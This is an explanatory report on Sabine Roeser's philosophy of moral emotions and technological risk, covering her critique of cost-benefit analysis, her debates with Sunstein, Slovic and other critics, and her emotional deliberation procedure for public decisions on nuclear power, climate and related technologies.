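# Sabine Roeser on moral emotions, technological risk and artificial intelligence

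## Who is Sabine Roeser, and what does she think is missing from risk assessment?

Sabine Roeser is a philosopher and professor of ethics at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands. She works on the ethics of technological risk, such as how a society should decide whether to accept a nuclear power station, a new vaccine or an underground store of carbon dioxide. Her central claim is that emotions such as compassion, indignation and fear can show people what is morally at stake in these decisions. She thinks standard risk assessment leaves out much of what is morally at stake, and that experts and policymakers make this worse when they treat the public's emotions as irrational.

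Roeser first trained as a painter in Maastricht, then took master's degrees in philosophy and political science at the University of Amsterdam, according to her TU Delft profile. She finished her doctorate at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam in 2002. It was in metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and whether anyone can know them to be true. The arts festival transmediale gives the thesis title as *Ethical Intuitions and Emotions*, and she later combined these two subjects in a theory she calls affectual intuitionism, according to which moral intuitions are typically emotions. She has worked at TU Delft since 2001 and has spent much of that time teaching ethics to engineers. From 2010 to 2015 she led a research group there on moral emotions and risk politics. In her inaugural lecture in February 2013, announced in the news item *Choosing new technology?* (2013), she argued that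 emotions "bring moral views to the surface" and that responsible innovation needs those views.

Roeser also advises governments and has sat on committees on nuclear energy, genetic modification, climate policy and public health. TU Delft's *Royal Honour for Sabine Roeser* (2024) reports that she has also sat on the advisory board of a Dutch programme on radioactive waste. She is one of six principal investigators of Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies, a ten-year research programme across several Dutch universities. According to TU Delft's *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies*, the programme studies how technologies such as robotics and artificial intelligence unsettle the concepts people use in moral thinking. She was its vice-chair from 2019 to 2024 and now co-leads its work on emotions and on art.

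### Probability times harm

Conventional risk management starts by calculating "probability x unwanted effect", as Roeser (2019) puts it in *Moral Emotions and Risky Technologies*, and usually measures the effect in deaths per year. The analyst then weighs the result against the technology's benefits to judge whether they are worth the risk. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein is a leading defender of this method. Sunstein (2005), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, recounts that US presidents had by then required it for major regulations for over twenty years, and had told agencies to regulate only where the benefits justified the costs.

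Take two imaginary power plants. Each has a 1-in-1,000 chance, every year, of an accident that would kill 1,000 people:

0.001 × 1,000 = 1 expected death a year

Suppose they also produce the same amount of electricity at the same price. The calculation rates them as equally good. The first plant stands beside a group of villages. Nobody asked the villagers whether they wanted it, and the electricity goes to a city rather than to them. The second stands beside a town whose residents studied the risk, agreed to it and get the electricity. Most people would think the first plant worse, for reasons the calculation leaves out.

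Roeser would say that the difference lies in fairness (who bears the risk and who gets the benefit) and in autonomy (whether people accepted the risk or had it forced on them). In *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk* (2012), she explains that cost-benefit analysis misses these considerations because it is close to utilitarianism, the moral theory that people should bring about the greatest total benefit. Philosophers have long objected that utilitarianism ignores distribution, consent and motive, and the same objections apply to cost-benefit analysis. She also thinks a catastrophic risk can be morally worse than a chronic one with the same expected toll. A stretch of road that kills one person every year has the same expected toll as either plant, but a road authority can learn from each crash and improve the road. A meltdown may be impossible to stop once it has begun, and its effects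 can reach people who are not yet born.

An analyst could answer that the method can give extra weight to deaths among people who did not consent, which would make the first plant come out worse after all. In an essay for the magazine Psyche, *Emotions should be in the heart of complex political debates*, Roeser grants that quantitative methods can include more than they usually do, but says that broadening them requires ethical and emotional reflection. Somebody has to decide how much extra a villager's death should count, and arithmetic cannot settle that. It seems right that values have to come from outside the calculation, but this does not yet show that people should get them from emotions.

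Roeser does not want feelings to replace the figures. In *‘The right to lead a flourishing life’*, an early interview with the university newspaper Delta, she said emotions should play no part in answering quantitative questions, such as how many reactors have melted down. But she thinks emotions are needed to answer moral questions, such as which outcomes are bad and whether a given chance of them is acceptable.

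Roeser bases part of her case on evidence about what ordinary people mean by "risk", which the psychologist Paul Slovic has studied since the 1970s. She reports that when Slovic's team asked lay people how many deaths a technology caused each year, their estimates came close to those of experts, but the two groups gave different answers when asked how *risky* it was. Slovic drew up a list of 18 further considerations behind lay judgements, including whether people take on the risk voluntarily and whether risks and benefits fall on the same people. Roeser concludes that the public has a richer concept of risk than experts do, and that it is much closer to that of moral philosophers.

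In *The Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2001) reads Slovic's collected papers differently. In the studies Sunstein picks out, people overestimated deaths from tornadoes, botulism and homicide, underestimated deaths from stroke, asthma and diabetes, and wrongly believed that accidents kill more people than disease. The two summaries need not contradict each other, since people can get the rough scale of many dangers right and still make predictable mistakes. But it seems too generous to say that the public has its facts straight and differs from the experts only in its values.

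### Feeling as a shortcut

Slovic and others then found that feelings drive much of lay people's judgement about risk. This makes that judgement harder to defend as reasonable, because many psychologists believe feelings are irrational.

The dominant framework, dual-process theory, divides thinking into two systems. The first is fast, intuitive, emotional and older in evolution, while the second is slow, analytical and tiring to use. In the version Roeser opposes, the first system is adequate for everyday life but prone to bias, and reliable knowledge requires the second. Some scholars have applied this to ethics. The psychologist Joshua Greene found that people who make cost-benefit moral judgements use areas of the brain associated with reasoning, and that people who put respect for persons first use areas associated with emotion. Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer infer that cost-benefit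 judgements come from the better source. If they are right, the discomfort most people feel about the villagers' plant is a gut reaction that clear thinking ought to override.

Slovic's own position is milder. In *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, Slovic, Peters and colleagues contrast "risk as feelings", the instinctive reaction to danger, with "risk as analysis". By "affect" they mean a sense that something is good or bad, which is fainter than full-blown fear. People use the affect heuristic when they rely on that sense instead of weighing the pros and cons. In one example, experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists had to decide whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. Of those told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused. Of those told that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so, which is the same risk, only 21% refused.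 Follow-up studies suggested that the percentage made people picture one fairly harmless person, while the frequency made them picture violent patients. Since the participants were professionals, the shortcut is not limited to an uninformed public.

A second line of evidence comes from a 2000 experiment by Slovic, Melissa Finucane and others. They told people about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology and found that opinions of the other shifted as well. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, who rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales before and after reading a short text. A text that stressed high risk lowered the rating of benefits by about one point, and one that stressed high benefits lowered the rating of risk by about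 0.6. But playing down the benefits did not make people think the risks were higher. The pattern is fairly solid, but neither experiment showed that affect causes it. People may simply take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

Slovic and colleagues warn that the affect heuristic misleads people, for instance when advertisers exploit it to sell cigarettes. Yet they also write that "affect is essential to rational action" and find strong elements of rationality in both systems. In the Psyche essay, Roeser names Slovic and Daniel Kahneman as psychologists who set reason against emotion, which is too harsh a reading of Slovic. She is fairer to him in the 2012 chapter, where she borrows his idea that emotions show us what we value.

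Sunstein is the more serious opponent. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argues that when people feel strong emotions, they focus on how bad an outcome would be and stop attending to how likely it is. They may treat a 1% chance of disaster almost like a 99% chance, which no sensible account of rationality allows. Governments that respond to such fears spend heavily on small dangers and neglect large ones. Sunstein's best illustration comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency, which in the late 1980s compared the public's ranking of health risks with that of its own experts. The public's top five included radioactive waste and radiation from nuclear accidents, neither of which the experts ranked at all. Indoor radon, a radioactive gas, came near the bottom of the public's list, but the experts rated it high. The agency noted with concern that its policies and budget seemed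 to follow the public's priorities. The argument is moral as well as technical, since people can die from dangers that nobody fears.

Sunstein's criticism of emotion is limited. He says that emotional reactions to risk are usually based on thinking, and concedes in a footnote that ordinary people sometimes care, rationally, about values that experts disregard. In *Misfearing* (2006), he states the resulting rule: "Democracies respond to people's values, but not their errors." In the example of the two plants, a regulator following this rule could act on the villagers' complaint that nobody asked them, but not on a belief that the accident is a hundred times more likely than it is.

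Slovic, who by this time was openly arguing against Sunstein, did not think that values and errors could be separated so neatly. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) argue that cultural outlooks pervade people's judgements of risk, including those of experts, and that a democracy should not simply dismiss public perceptions as faulty reasoning. Roeser and Sunstein disagree less than it first appears, since both think that policy should respond to values. But Roeser thinks that emotions are a way of finding out what those values are, while Sunstein regards strong emotion mainly as a source of mistakes about probabilities.

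### The stalemate

Roeser believes that public debates about technology keep failing in the same way. Experts say the risk is negligible and call their opponents emotional. The opponents feel that nobody is listening and become more fixed in their opposition. Policymakers then tend to take one of two approaches. In what Roeser calls the technocratic approach, they base decisions on quantitative information and treat the public's worries as irrelevant. In the populist approach, they treat the public's will as final, either out of respect for democracy or because a policy without support will fail.

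Roeser rejects both the technocratic and the populist response to public emotion because both assume that it is irrational and neither asks what it is about. Technocrats ignore the emotion, while populists give in to it. People who are angry about a planned waste site, for example, may have noticed that the benefits go elsewhere, and an official could overrule them or cancel the project without finding that out. Her alternative, emotional deliberation, is a procedure for asking what people's emotions are about.

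Sunstein had already used "technocratic" and "populist" for the two camps in 2001, but his technocrats admit that science leaves gaps and cannot determine policy by itself. Roeser's technocrat, who relies on formal methods alone, is a more extreme type and probably a rarer one. Her description of populist policymakers also varies. In The Philosophers' Magazine's *Uncertainty, risk and moral emotions*, they take public emotion as a reason to prohibit or restrict a technology, whereas in the 2019 slides they exploit it to create support for one.

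Still, the technocratic failure does happen. In *An Emotional Deliberation Approach to Risk*, Roeser and Pesch (2016) describe a plan to store captured carbon dioxide under the Dutch town of Barendrecht. Two government ministers opened a local debate by telling the audience that it did not really matter what anyone said, because the decision had already been made. The audience was furious, and the government ultimately withdrew the plan. Groningen, another candidate region, then refused as well, saying it did not want to be the "drain of the Netherlands". That is a complaint about fairness, and an estimate of the chance of a leak would not have addressed it. This one case does not show that Barendrecht would have agreed if the ministers had listened.

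Four books that Roeser edited, alone or with others, show how she moved from this criticism to her own theory. *The Ethics of Technological Risk* (2009), edited with Lotte Asveld, argued that judging a risk requires considering justice, fairness and autonomy as well as quantities. *Emotions and Risky Technologies* (2010) added the emotions, and its publisher billed it as the first book on moral emotions about risky technologies. Its first part presents her opponents' view of emotions as distortions, and only its last part treats them as a guide to acceptable risk. The *Handbook of Risk Theory* (2012), of which she was editor-in-chief, runs to more than a thousand pages and covers feelings, responsibility and fair distribution alongside decision theory and safety analysis. In *Emotion and Value* (2014), edited with Cain Todd, she turned from technology to how emotions relate to values in general.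 Her case against the technocrats depends on the answer, because if emotions give no insight into value, a regulator can learn from the villagers' indignation only that they are upset.

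## Can emotions give us knowledge of what is right or wrong about a risk?

Roeser thinks the villagers' indignation can amount to knowledge. An official who listened to them would then learn that it is unfair to put the power plant there, as well as how the villagers feel. She set out the general theory in *Moral Emotions and Intuitions* (2011), where she argues that people need both intuitions and emotions to have objective moral knowledge. She applied it to technology in *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2017). The philosophers Madeleine Hayenhjelm, Sven Nyholm and Steffen Steinert later published commentaries on that book, and Roeser answered them in a 2020 article with the same title.

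### An intuition that one feels

Affectual intuitionism combines ethical intuitionism with a cognitive theory of emotions. Ethical intuitionists observe that moral arguments eventually reach beliefs that no further argument supports. Someone who calls the plant unfair relies on the belief that villagers matter as much as city dwellers, and may have no more basic reason for it. Intuitionists hold that such a belief can still be justified. Roeser's example is a racist who denies that all human beings have equal worth and argues consistently from there. The reasoning may be valid, so the mistake must lie in the starting point. Traditional intuitionists, such as the British philosopher W. D. Ross, thought that we grasp the right starting points through reason, much as a mathematician grasps an axiom.

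According to a cognitive theory, an emotion contains a judgement. In the 2012 handbook chapter, Roeser uses the example of guilt. Real guilt involves feeling pangs, but also believing that one did something wrong. Some scholars think the belief causes the feeling, and others think the feeling causes the belief, but Roeser thinks the two are inseparable. An emotion of this kind can therefore provide the judgements that traditional intuitionists attributed to reason. Someone who feels compassion for the villagers, for example, already judges that they are badly off, without inferring it from a principle.

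This puts her between two traditions. Rationalists think that morality is objective and emotions are subjective, and conclude that emotions cannot reveal moral truths. Sentimentalists base morality on emotions and, on her account, treat both as subjective. Roeser agrees with the rationalists that moral truths do not depend on what anyone believes, and with the sentimentalists that people typically discover them through emotions. In her view, the plant is unfair whether or not anyone resents it, and resentment is how people notice the unfairness.

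### The parallel with colour vision

In the 2017 book, Roeser compares how people gain moral knowledge from emotions with how they learn what colour something is by seeing it. The tomato and villager examples are this report's own.

| Step | Colour | Morality |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | A person is able to see colours. | A person is able to feel moral emotions. |
| Experience | She sees a red tomato. | She feels indignation that nobody asked the villagers. |
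| Belief | Unless something counts against it, she thereby believes that the tomato is red. | Unless something counts against it, she thereby believes that the village was wronged. |
| Knowledge | If her belief is justified and true, she knows it. | If her belief is justified and true, she knows it. |

Roeser adds that knowledge may require more than justification and truth. The comparison leaves room for error at the third and fourth steps, so an emotion is evidence that can mislead. A villager who learns that her neighbours voted for the plant should reconsider her indignation, just as a shopper who learns that the shop has red lighting should stop trusting the look of the tomato.

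The comparison with perception is also loose, because eyes respond to light, but unfairness gives off nothing that a person could detect. Roeser answers that moral truths "supervene" on ordinary facts, which means that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. In her view, people first have to learn the facts, through their senses or from science, and then need emotions to be sensitive to the moral truths that depend on those facts. She has kept the comparison, describing emotions as "moral perceptions" in slides for a talk (Roeser, 2024).

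The book defends three claims, in this order:

1. Moral emotions are necessary for moral knowledge.
2. Moral emotions contain moral judgements.
3. Moral intuitions are paradigmatically moral emotions, and both are states of belief.

Roeser writes that the three claims get stronger as they go on. That seems doubtful, because the opening claim is in one respect the strongest, since "necessary" allows no exceptions while "paradigmatically" allows some.

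In the reply to her critics, Roeser lists emotion as only one of three capacities that people need for moral knowledge. Empirical knowledge gets the facts right, such as the 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident. Logical reasoning keeps a position consistent, so that someone who objects to one plant also objects to a similar one elsewhere. Emotions show what is morally important in a situation and what it means to the people involved. They also allow people to extend compassion from friends and family to strangers, which she admits is especially hard. She thinks all three capacities can go wrong and that each needs its own kind of check. In her view, people cannot test a moral insight by observation and logic alone, just as they cannot test a proof by experiment.

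### Rereading Slovic

Roeser was already writing about the role of emotions in judging risks in 2006. In *Ethical intuitions about risks*, Roeser (2007) makes a parallel case for intuitions. She accepts psychologists' finding that intuition is a bad guide to the size of a risk, but argues that it may be both legitimate and unavoidable for judging whether the risk is acceptable.

Roeser (2010) later defended intuitions and emotions together in *Intuitions, emotions and gut reactions in decisions about risks*. Greene and another psychologist, Jonathan Haidt, had produced evidence that people judge moral questions by gut feeling and find reasons afterwards, if at all. Roeser replied that a moral emotion can result from reflection as well as start it, so it need not be a gut reaction. A person might read about radioactive waste for a month and only then feel responsible towards people who will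 live near it in a thousand years.

Roeser objects to dual-process theory mainly because an emotion like that sense of responsibility has features of both the fast system and the slow one. She also cites a survey in which scientists were more worried than the public about some risks of nanotechnology. Since the scientists presumably knew more, their worry is hard to attribute to ignorance.

In rereading Slovic, Roeser also connects his two findings, that lay people have a richer concept of risk and that feelings drive much of their judgement. She proposes that people notice unfairness and lack of consent *because* they respond emotionally. In her essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, she describes what different emotions can reveal. Compassion can draw attention to an unfair distribution of risks and benefits, and indignation to a risk that people did not choose. Fear can be a response to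 a real threat to well-being, disgust to the unclear moral status of clones, and enthusiasm to a technology's benefits.

Slovic wanted analysis to correct feeling, whereas Roeser wants each to correct the other. In the 2019 slides, she recommends science and statistics to correct the probability neglect that Sunstein warned about. She recommends moral emotions to correct what she calls "complexity neglect", roughly the technocrat's habit of leaving out everything that is hard to count.

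Slovic's data show that lay judgement is more emotional than expert judgement and covers more considerations, which is compatible with Roeser's reading but does not establish it. People might equally well notice that nobody consulted the villagers and get angry as a result. Avramova and Inbar's psychology review, *Emotion and moral judgment*, distinguishes three increasingly strong claims about emotion, the least controversial being that emotions follow from moral judgements. Roeser can answer that in her theory the anger *is* the judgement, so neither comes first. But Slovic's surveys were not designed to test that claim about what emotions are.

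Roeser's reading, that emotions reveal values, also fits some of Slovic's results much better than others. It fits anger about a waste site, but not the clinicians who became more cautious about a patient when they read the same risk as a frequency instead of a percentage. The two descriptions are morally identical, so the extra alarm cannot have been a response to anything moral. Roeser can accept this, since she grants that fear in particular can mislead, but it means her reading cannot be a general account of Slovic's findings.

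Greene and Singer think Greene's brain scans discredit respect-for-persons judgements, while Roeser infers from the same scans that cost-benefit thinking leaves something out. The scans cannot settle this disagreement, because each inference depends on a prior view about whether emotions are reliable. *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment* describes a wider dispute between scholars who expect brain research to settle old ethical debates and others who deny that it has any bearing on what is right.

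### The evidence from brain damage

Roeser's main empirical argument that emotions are necessary for judging particular cases comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who described his patients in *Descartes' Error* (1994). She reports that they had been pleasant and considerate before their brain damage, but afterwards they no longer felt emotions, treated others rudely and could not make concrete practical or moral judgements. Yet they scored as well as before on IQ tests and still knew that one should not lie, steal or kill. They also took large risks in the Iowa gambling task, a laboratory card game in which the decks with the biggest wins lose money in the long run.

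Roeser misidentifies the brain region that was damaged in the considerate people who became rude. Her 2012 chapter places the damage in the "amygdala in the prefrontal cortex", the magazine essay also names the amygdala, and a passage that Hayenhjelm quotes from the book speaks of "amygdala patients". The amygdala is deep in the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain. Mackenzie (2010), in *Emotions reflection and moral agency*, gives the correct site for these patients, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is low down behind the forehead. The error does not defeat Roeser's argument, because both regions contribute to emotion. Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues reported in 1999 that people with amygdala damage also do badly at the gambling task.

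The larger problem is that the patients may have kept some moral knowledge without the emotions. If they still knew that lying and killing are wrong, that counts against the claim that moral knowledge in general requires emotions. Roeser could reply that they learned those rules while their emotions still worked. The younger patients whom Mackenzie mentions support Roeser's view better, since their damage seems to have left them morally incompetent, as one would expect if people need emotions to learn morality.

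It is also unclear whether the adults had lost knowledge or only the motivation to act on it. A man who insults his colleagues may know that he is hurting them. In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues tested judgement more directly by giving moral scenarios to six people with ventromedial prefrontal damage. The patients answered most scenarios much as other people did, but they were more willing to approve of harming someone directly to save more people, for example by smothering a crying baby so that soldiers do not find a group in hiding. So they could judge particular cases, at least imaginary ones, but had less of the usual resistance to sacrificing a person. Both Roeser and Greene could welcome this result, Roeser as a sign that emotion supports respect for persons.

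Roeser's other evidence is that psychopaths, whom she calls sociopaths, often reason well but lack emotions and the capacity for concrete moral judgement. This claim has become harder to maintain since 2012, when Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl asked 109 prisoners to distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Some component traits of psychopathy predicted how well the prisoners did, but their overall psychopathy scores did not, so it may be that many psychopaths know what is wrong but do not care.

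The clinical evidence makes it fairly plausible that emotions help people to learn morality, to act on it and to resist certain harms. It does not show that people need emotions to know a moral truth.

### Distant cases and mistaken emotions

Hayenhjelm accepts that emotions can reveal what matters in a situation someone is facing, but points out that decisions about risk seldom involve such situations. The victims may be unknown or not yet born, and each person may see only a fragment of the whole. An emotion can respond only to the case as somebody has described it, so the description determines much of what will seem important. The experiment with the clinicians illustrates this worry well, although she does not use it.

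Roeser replies that people also have emotions about complex and faraway situations, and should. She grants that emotions are less reliable in abstract thinking than in concrete thinking, but says that people who reason at a distance may lose sight of what a decision does to those affected. She adds that hard cases are hard for reason too, and that feeling torn can be a sign of a real dilemma. This is a reasonable defence of using emotions in abstract cases, but she concedes a good deal, because most of her own examples, from nuclear waste to climate change, are the distant, complex cases where she thinks emotions are more fallible.

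Hayenhjelm also asks what makes a moral emotion correct. Someone unsure of an object's colour can take it outside and look again. But if one person sees an act as cruel and another sees it as just, looking again may not help, because their different moral beliefs shape what they feel. Roeser wants people to check their emotions using reason and other emotions, such as compassion, but Hayenhjelm does not see how they could tell when a check had worked.

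Roeser answers that the standard is the moral truth itself. Because people have only fallible means of reaching it, she says they should listen to those who disagree with them and be wary even of agreement, which may be groupthink. She adds that rationalists are no better off, which is fair, since a utilitarian cannot confirm without relying on morality that total benefit is what counts. But this does not solve the problem with the comparison to colour. Saying that a correct emotion matches the moral truth does not help someone find out whether her own emotion does. The final step of the parallel requires a *justified* belief, so Roeser needs to say more than she does here.

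### Does she need moral realism?

Nyholm (2020), in *In Evaluating Technological Risks, When and Why Should We Consult Our Emotions?*, thinks Roeser has taken on a burden she could put down. He begins with residents of Arizona who threw rocks at experimental self-driving cars and slashed their tyres, after an Uber test car had killed a local person. One man complained that he did not want to be the companies' "real-world mistake". Nyholm thinks a short argument is enough to show why people in that position should consult their anger:

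1. Emotions make clear to us what our values are.
2. In ethical reasoning we should use the full range of our values.
3. So in ethical reasoning we should consult our emotions.

None of this requires moral facts or an ability to perceive them. Nyholm cites a survey of users of the website PhilPapers, mostly academic philosophers, in which 56.4% accepted or leaned towards moral realism. But he thinks most realists would reject Roeser's version. Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon, for instance, believe in moral truths but deny that these are part of the world in any sense that would let people perceive them. They think people find moral truths by argument. Nyholm argues that a practical proposal should not depend on a theory that most philosophers reject, though he does not claim that Roeser is wrong.

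Roeser agrees that people can accept her views on emotion and risk without accepting her moral realism. She keeps the realism because she thinks it strengthens her position, and she names several philosophers with similar views, including Jonathan Dancy and David Enoch. In the book she argued that if there were no moral truths, people "might just as well throw dice or appoint a dictator". Nyholm replies that serious debate requires only shared standards for telling better arguments from worse ones. Roeser returns to the example of the consistent racist to argue that good arguments from a false starting point lead to false conclusions, in ethics as in science.

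Nyholm's argument is safer for policy but proves less. It shows that the Arizonans' anger is a guide to what they value, which even Sunstein could accept. It does not show that they were right to feel wronged, and a xenophobe's fear is equally a guide to what the xenophobe values. Roeser understandably wants to be able to call one of these emotions accurate and the other mistaken. But realism guarantees only that there is an answer and does not help people find it, so she gains less from it than she suggests.

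### Necessary or important?

Steinert asks whether moral emotions are the only kind of intuition and, if some intuitions are unemotional, why emotions deserve priority. Roeser replies that "parsimony is overrated" and that there may well be purely rational intuitions, though intuitions are typically emotional.

If, as Roeser concedes, a purely rational intuition can give someone moral knowledge, then emotions are not necessary for moral knowledge, and the book's opening claim is false as written. In the same reply, Roeser says she had argued throughout "in terms of importance of emotions rather than necessity". The publisher's summary does refer to an "important role", but the book itself claims necessity, and the 2012 chapter calls emotions necessary for moral judgements about risk. Roeser also keeps the stronger language in her reply, where she includes emotions among the capacities that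 "are needed to gain moral knowledge".

Two other remarks in the reply suggest a way to reconcile these statements. The first is that general moral beliefs grow out of particular experiences, which tend to be emotional, and that the emotion fades as the belief becomes more abstract. A person could then apply a rule about consent with little emotion, although nobody would have arrived at the rule without feeling. The second is that people *fully understand* why agony is bad only through emotional experience. Similarly, someone who has never seen colours can know that tomatoes are red because other people have told him, but he does not know what red looks like. On this reading, people can have moral knowledge without emotion, at least second-hand, but not full moral understanding. This seems the most defensible version of her view, and it is consistent with the patients who remembered the rules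 but behaved badly.

It is also less of a threat to the technocrat. Philosophers have already written about fairness, autonomy and consent, and a risk assessor could put all three on a checklist without consulting anyone's feelings. Roeser would answer that the assessor cannot learn from a checklist what consent means to these villagers, or whether a public meeting held after the decision counts as asking them. She would have to show that their emotions reveal such things, and that a careful, unemotional assessor would miss them.

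## How should emotions enter public decisions about technology?

In January 2013, about two hundred residents of Loppersum, in the Dutch province of Groningen, went to meet the minister of economic affairs, some of them wearing hard hats. Research had shown that gas extraction under their homes could cause stronger earthquakes. According to *Choosing new technology?*, Roeser advised the minister to take the residents' emotions seriously as well as the costs and benefits. This is hard to do, because an angry meeting can end without anyone finding out what the anger is about. Roeser proposes a procedure for finding out, which she calls emotional deliberation.

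### From a feeling to a decision

Roeser and Pesch want to reform methods of public participation, such as citizens' juries and focus groups. Participants are welcome to contribute local knowledge and arguments, but debate leaders often tell those who become emotional to be rational. Roeser and Pesch think this favours people with training in detached argument and shuts out others, such as working-class communities. They trace the problem to deliberative democracy, the theory that political decisions should come from citizens exchanging reasons. This is probably unfair to the theorists, most of whom contrast reason with arbitrary power rather than with emotion, and have always given emotion a role. But Roeser and Pesch could still be right about how the meetings are run.

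Their paper gives eight guidelines, and Roeser's 2017 book has a similar list of ten. *Emotional Deliberation approach infographic* (Roeser, 2026) presents the approach in three parts (content, process and example questions) for policymakers and people who organise or chair public events. The guidelines from 2016 fit the same headings. On content, participants should discuss values and emotions as well as scientific evidence. On process, experts should sit with the public instead of on a stage, and speak sparingly so that audience members can answer each other. Organisers should explain what will happen to people's contributions, and the outcome must be open, which it was not in Barendrecht.

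The questions are easiest to understand from an example. Suppose that a resident at a public meeting says, "I am afraid of this reactor." An official might reply that he respects her feelings but that the science is against her. Roeser and Pesch would have the chair ask, "What are you afraid of?" She could mean several things:

| Her fear | What she values | What might answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The reactor will probably melt down. | Safety | An accurate estimate of the risk |
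| The company would hide a fault. | Honesty | Inspectors whom the company does not pay |
| Her village takes the risk and a city gets the electricity. | Fairness | Another site, or a share of the benefits |
| Her grandchildren will have to look after the waste. | Responsibility to later generations | A credible plan for the waste |

If someone fears a meltdown because she thinks it is likely, an expert can give her an estimate of how likely it is, and her fear may fade. If it persists, Roeser and Pesch suggest that it is probably about something other than the scientific facts, such as a lack of trust in the authorities.

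That inference seems too quick. Steinert and Roeser (2020), in *Emotions, values and technology*, discuss people who believe that flying is perfectly safe and are still afraid of it. They think that such a "recalcitrant" emotion may reflect a concern that the person cannot yet put into words, but that it can also distort her judgement. Another of the sample questions, "Under what conditions would you be less worried?", might help to show whether a fear that persists despite the facts is an insight or something closer to a phobia. If independent inspectors would reassure the resident, she has identified a problem that the government can fix. If nothing would reassure her, her answer is harder to interpret, since she may have a phobia or may think that nobody is entitled to impose the risk on her.

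The chair then asks the resident whether she can understand someone from the other group, such as a neighbour living beside the coal plant the reactor would replace, and what she would do if she were in charge. Roeser thinks that taking the policymaker's role requires people to go beyond their initial emotional response. The resident may still oppose the reactor, but she now has to consider where else the electricity should come from.

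The procedure does not determine whether the government should appoint inspectors, move the reactor, cancel it, or build it anyway and explain why. Roeser and Pesch want officials to take seriously whatever considerations come up, but give no rule for weighing one resident's sense of unfairness against another's hope of a job. Roeser would probably not want such a rule, since she thinks moral judgements have to be made case by case. But without one, a minister could run the meeting well and still do what he had always intended.

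Sunstein could accept much of this, because the procedure is to correct errors about probability and then look for the values that remain. People could also state their values in a survey, which would cost less. The best argument for starting with emotions is that people may feel something is wrong before they can say what it is, and a list of values to tick would then not help them much.

Roeser and Pesch expect the procedure to produce fairer and morally better decisions, which people will be more willing to accept because they feel heard. Their paper does not test these predictions. In *Emotions, Risk, and Responsibility*, Roeser and Steinert (2023) say that more work is still needed on how best to use emotional deliberation in policymaking, and suggest trying it with citizen panels. A useful trial would assign panels at random to emotional deliberation or an ordinary consultation, then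 compare which moral considerations each group raised, how accurate their factual beliefs were afterwards, and whether people who lost the argument accepted the result.

### Reactors, climate and bombs

Roeser uses the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant to argue that assessing risk takes imagination. Experts had proposed higher sea barriers, but nobody built them because a tsunami large enough to require them seemed unlikely. Roeser calls this a lack of imagination, and thinks an approach based on care would have been more likely to consider the full range of harms, including the loss of people's homes. An analyst could answer that the planners' mistake was to underestimate the probability. Imagination also cannot determine how high a wall should be, since one can always imagine a higher wave. Roeser accepts that caution has drawbacks too, because every source of energy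 does some harm. The case is therefore a good argument for considering unlikely disasters, but it does not show how much to spend on preventing them.

In her 2019 slides, Roeser calls emotions the "missing link" in climate communication because they make people more aware of the problem and more willing to act on it. These two roles can conflict, since a campaigner who wants to motivate people will choose whatever image moves them most, whether or not it helps them understand the problem. Roeser objects when officials use emotions to create support for a technology, so she needs to explain why using them to create support for climate policy is different. She could say that the audience must be free to examine the emotion and reject it, but few campaigns encourage this.

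Roeser and her Delft colleagues Behnam Taebi and Neelke Doorn have also written about geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to limit global warming. In *Passion for the Art of Morally Responsible Technology Development*, Roeser and Steinert (2019) ask whether geoengineering is merely a technological fix for a problem that people ought to address by changing their behaviour. Someone who feels uneasy about geoengineering for this reason might stay uneasy even if engineers could rule out every side effect, so an assessment that covered only side effects would miss the objection. The objection might still be a bad one, for example if people will not change their behaviour in time.

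Roeser criticizes how experts and leaders reason about nuclear weapons. Under the doctrine of mutually assured destruction, no nuclear state attacks another, because the victim would retaliate and both would perish. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons therefore help keep the peace. In *The Existential Risks of Nuclear Weapons*, Roeser (2026) replies that they have not stopped conventional wars, including one between India and Pakistan, and that accidents have nearly started a nuclear war several times. She calls the doctrine "hyperrational" because it treats the survival of humanity like a game of chess. Once an attack has begun, retaliation only adds to the destruction, and she thinks concern for humanity might lead a leader to accept defeat instead. But a government that announced this in advance would weaken its threat to retaliate.

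This is a flaw in the doctrine, but people do not need compassion to find it. Game theorists have long discussed whether a threat is credible if carrying it out would be pointless. Compassion could also make an attack more likely, since an enemy who expects a leader not to retaliate has less to fear. Roeser's argument works better as a case for joint disarmament, which she thinks states could verify through inspections, than as advice to a country that still depends on deterrence. She mentions AI once in the paper, alongside climate change, as another existential risk that people have to put out of their minds to get on with their lives.

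### What artists and engineers can add

Many of these dangers are so distant or unfamiliar that people may have no strong feelings about them. Roeser thinks art can help by making them concrete. Roeser and Steinert use the term "techno-art" for art and literature that reflect on the promise and risks of technology. Their examples include Patricia Piccinini's sculptures of human-animal hybrids, which are both appealing and disturbing and raise the question of what people would owe such creatures. They also describe a US competition to design warning signs about nuclear waste for people living thousands of years from now. Designers of such signs have to imagine readers who may not know any present-day language.

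Roeser and Steinert also refer to a 2018 case study that Roeser wrote with Veronica Alfano and Caroline Nevejan, on art about brain-computer interfaces. These devices turn signals from the brain into commands for a machine. Few people have used one, so participants in a public meeting about them would have little experience to draw on. An engineer can measure how often a device misreads its user, but people cannot learn from that figure whether they would still feel responsible for what the machine did. They could get some idea from an installation that let them move an object by concentrating, and sometimes moved it when they had not meant to.

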